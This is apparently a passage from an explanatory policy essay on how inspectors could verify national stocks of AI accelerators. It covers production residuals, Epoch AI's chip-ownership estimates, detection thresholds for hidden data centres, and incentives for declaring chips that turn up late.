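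Finished accelerators can be counted individually, so their declared total has much less measurement error than a measurement of the nuclear material in a tank. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from production, where a known number of wafers yields an unknown number of working dies. Better production figures would help inspectors more than recounting the chips in data centres.

A state that hid 30,000 chips a year would stay within the memory estimate's annual margin of error of 36,000, and after five years it would have 150,000 hidden chips. Random errors partly cancel over time, so the five-year margin would be only about 80,000, and inspectors who added up the residuals would notice the discrepancy. But if the inspectors made the same mistake every year, such as using a packaging yield that was always slightly too low, the margin would grow to 180,000, which is large enough to cover the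 hidden chips.

### A correct declaration can still be incomplete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. In the example, the declaration would still omit 120,000 chips even if all 600,000 declared accelerators were where the state says they are, with the right identifiers.

The production estimate tests completeness, but only for factories whose wafers the inspectors have counted. It also says nothing about older chips. Suppose the state declares an opening stock of 1 million accelerators and a closing stock of 1.6 million, with no imports, exports or destruction:

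1,000,000 + 720,000 = 1,720,000 expected, against 1,600,000 declared

The residual is again 120,000. If the state also has 200,000 older accelerators that it has never declared, they are missing from both the opening and the closing stock, so they do not change the residual that year or in any later year.

Nuclear inspectors deal with the two problems separately. According to Baker, they check declared accounts by measuring material, verifying the layout of buildings and keeping facilities under surveillance. To find undeclared facilities, they rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own limited information, and then investigate the suspect site. They do this much more often under agreements called Additional Protocols, which set a lower political bar for such inspections. A large production residual could also give inspectors grounds to demand a wider search,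 though unlike most tips it would not tell them where to look.

Baker and colleagues describe a related check on how owners use their chips, called compute accounting. Inspectors use sensors outside the chips to help estimate how much computing a group of data centres has done, then compare this total with the work the operator has declared. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of it, the operator can't have run a large secret project in those data centres. The operator could still have run one somewhere else, so this check also depends on a complete list of sites.

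### How many chips have a known owner

No real inspectorate keeps such an account, but researchers have tried to work out who owns the chips that companies have sold. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to examine how much computing power could be hidden. They report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners whom the data do not name individually, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

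These figures are described as numbers of chips, but Epoch AI's data show that they are H100-equivalents. The evidence is China's share, because Huawei's chips and the models Nvidia designed for China add up to about 3 million chips in Epoch AI's sales table but only 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The world total is about 20 million in either unit, so it doesn't show which one the figures use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million, and the physical chips in the sales table add up to about 20.7 million.

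The mistake does little harm to their argument, which concerns computing power, but it would mislead anyone planning a register. Inspectors would have about 3 million Chinese-owned chips to record, nearly three times the 1.12 million figure. Much of the difference comes from Nvidia's H20, a model made for China to comply with export controls. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes a conversion in which an H20 equals only 0.15 of an H100.

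"Traced" also means something weaker here than it does for guns, because Epoch AI estimated where the chips went rather than following serial numbers from a factory to a buyer. For most of Nvidia's output, it divided estimated sales among the largest customers, using Nvidia's statements about its revenue, analysts' estimates and the customers' spending. It assigned all Huawei Ascends to China because it had found no evidence of significant sales abroad. That assumption is sensible, but it does not identify who in China has them.

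The Chinese figure is also incomplete. Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, so they leave out every Chinese maker except Huawei. The 1.12 million also appears to exclude smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling would raise it to nearly 1.8 million, still without chips from the other Chinese makers.

Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the 4.5 million without a named owner could be traced with more work, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The reasoning is sound, since nobody can hide more chips than exist, but the bound depends on an accurate total. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected a mistake on 15 April 2026 in how it subtracted Oracle's chips, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents.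 The error was about as large as the amount Koopmanschap and Barten suggest might be unaccounted for, and they do not say whether their figures predate the correction.

Epoch AI can check its estimates much better when a company publishes several independent figures. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 graphics processors at the end of 2024. For 2025 it disclosed only the power capacity of its data centres, from which Epoch AI estimated how many processors CoreWeave had added. Epoch AI then calculated that the whole fleet should have earned $4.93 billion, about 3 per cent below CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The close match partly reflects Epoch AI's assumptions about rental prices and how busy the chips were. Inspectors could still ask a Chinese data-centre company for its processor count, power capacity and revenue, and check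 whether the three agreed.

### Looking for the missing chips

In the invented example, inspectors now have good reason to believe that 50,000 to 94,000 H100-equivalents are missing, and they could look for the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is concealing the sites. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts, and nearly all that power turns into heat, which Scher and colleagues also name as a sign to look for.

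Cooling equipment makes a site of this size recognisable. The site typically has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, yet the building may cover just 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external feature.

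The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from a single test of a classifier, a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). With a sample of only four, the true detection rate for such small sites could still be as high as about one in two. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range.

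Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the program found. If it found ten, it might still miss up to a quarter of such sites in general. If it found thirty, it might miss up to about a tenth. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold depends on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

If the missing accelerators were all in one unconcealed building, that building would be five to nine times the threshold size, and inspectors would probably find it. If the owner divided them among ten buildings, each would hold between 5,000 and 9,400 H100-equivalents, which is below the threshold. The ten smaller sites would be less useful for training one large model, but they would work well for serving users or running separate experiments. They would also need more staff and more deliveries, so inspectors would have more chances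 to get a tip from an informant.

Electricity records could narrow the search, although they rarely identify a site alone. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount because it misses some Chinese ones. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. Below 1 megawatt, the candidates include ordinary businesses with large refrigerators. Inspectors would need the electricity company's cooperation, and an owner with a private generator could stay out of the company's records.

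Domestic Chinese chips might be slightly easier to find this way. Epoch AI's table lists both the Ascend 910C and the H100 at 700 watts, but the 910C has 0.77 times the computing capacity of an H100. The chips at a site using 910Cs would therefore draw about 30 per cent more power than those at an H100 site with the same computing capacity.

When concealment is deliberate, Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the whole residual in the example. Vibration sensors can reveal underground machinery, but inspectors must already suspect the site, because the sensors have to be placed nearby.

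Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme would need such searches only at the start of an agreement, because production controls would keep every later chip inside the system. Their argument relies on a concentrated supply chain, so it is much weaker for a country with its own chip factories and memory makers. Each year's production there could add to the hidden stock, and inspectors would have to repeat both the stock account and the search.

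### Registering chips that turn up late

Inspectors will sometimes find accelerators that the state should have declared earlier, for example when a data centre changes hands, an owner sends a faulty server for repair, or a search succeeds. The inspectors then need a way to add these chips to the account without counting them twice.

The inspectors should first make sure that each undeclared chip has a usable identifier, much as police should mark an illicit gun when they find it. Most chips already have one, so the inspectors can read the die IDs from a working accelerator and link them to a single package number. If the chip does not work or its software cannot be trusted, they can photograph the package and attach a tamper-evident label to identify it until a laboratory has examined it. They should compare the identifiers with the whole register, because an owner may have copied the number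 of a chip that the state declared elsewhere.

The record should state where and when the inspectors found the chip, who had it, what model it is and, if possible, when its maker finished it. The date of manufacture matters because it determines which part of the account is wrong. Suppose inspectors find 15,000 undeclared accelerators at the end of the example's first year. If the factory made them before the account began, the opening stock was too low:

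1,015,000 + 720,000 = 1,735,000 expected, against 1,615,000 now declared

The residual is still 120,000, and the search for the missing production should continue. If the factory made them during the year, the opening stock stays at 1 million:

1,000,000 + 720,000 = 1,720,000 expected, against 1,615,000 now declared

The residual falls to 105,000. A state could present old chips to fool an inspector who assumed that all newly found chips were part of the missing production. Die IDs would help if the maker disclosed which numbers it used in which months. A laboratory could also check whether the chip's design existed before the account began.

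Late finds also show how complete the register is. If a repair company checks 2,000 accelerators and finds 1,900 of them on the register, about 5 per cent of all accelerators may be missing from it. With 1.6 million chips on the register, that would mean about 84,000 are undeclared. The true figure is probably higher, because people hiding chips will avoid outside repairers.

A broad initial count would leave fewer chips to find later. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect governments to carry out a "census" of existing chips, using makers' records and any government registers. Aarne and Petrie would require even fairly small collections of chips to be registered, because the register would cost little to run and would make it easier to impose further checks if smaller collections turned out to be dangerous. They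 think the computing power still missing after that could be comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

The last decision is whether to penalise the owner. A pardon encourages people to come forward, while a penalty discourages them from hiding chips in the first place. Suppose an owner has 1,000 undeclared accelerators, declaring them would cost $2 million in moving and monitoring, and inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of finding them. A fine of more than $20 million for hidden chips makes declaring cheaper on average, but only if owners who come forward are exempt. If they also had to pay a $20 million fine, declaring would cost them $22 million, while hiding the chips would cost $2 million on average.

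That is a reason to pardon owners who report older chips by a deadline, say within a year of the agreement, and to impose the full penalty on those whom inspectors catch afterwards. Payment could also help. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips outright, and offer a lower price for broken ones so that inspectors can certify their destruction. The register would have to permanently retire the destroyed chips' identifiers so that nobody could reuse them on hidden chips.

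A government that hides chips is a harder case than a careless company. If it could correct its declaration at any time without penalty, it could keep a secret stock and claim to have just discovered it when inspectors were about to find it. But if every correction counted as a violation, honest officials would have a reason to conceal undeclared chips they found later. A reasonable compromise would be to accept corrections that a government makes before an inspection is announced, and to treat as a violation any large group of undeclared chips that inspectors find first or that its factories made after the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how to respond to violations, so the states negotiating an agreement would have to set these rules, preferably before anyone finds an undeclared chip.
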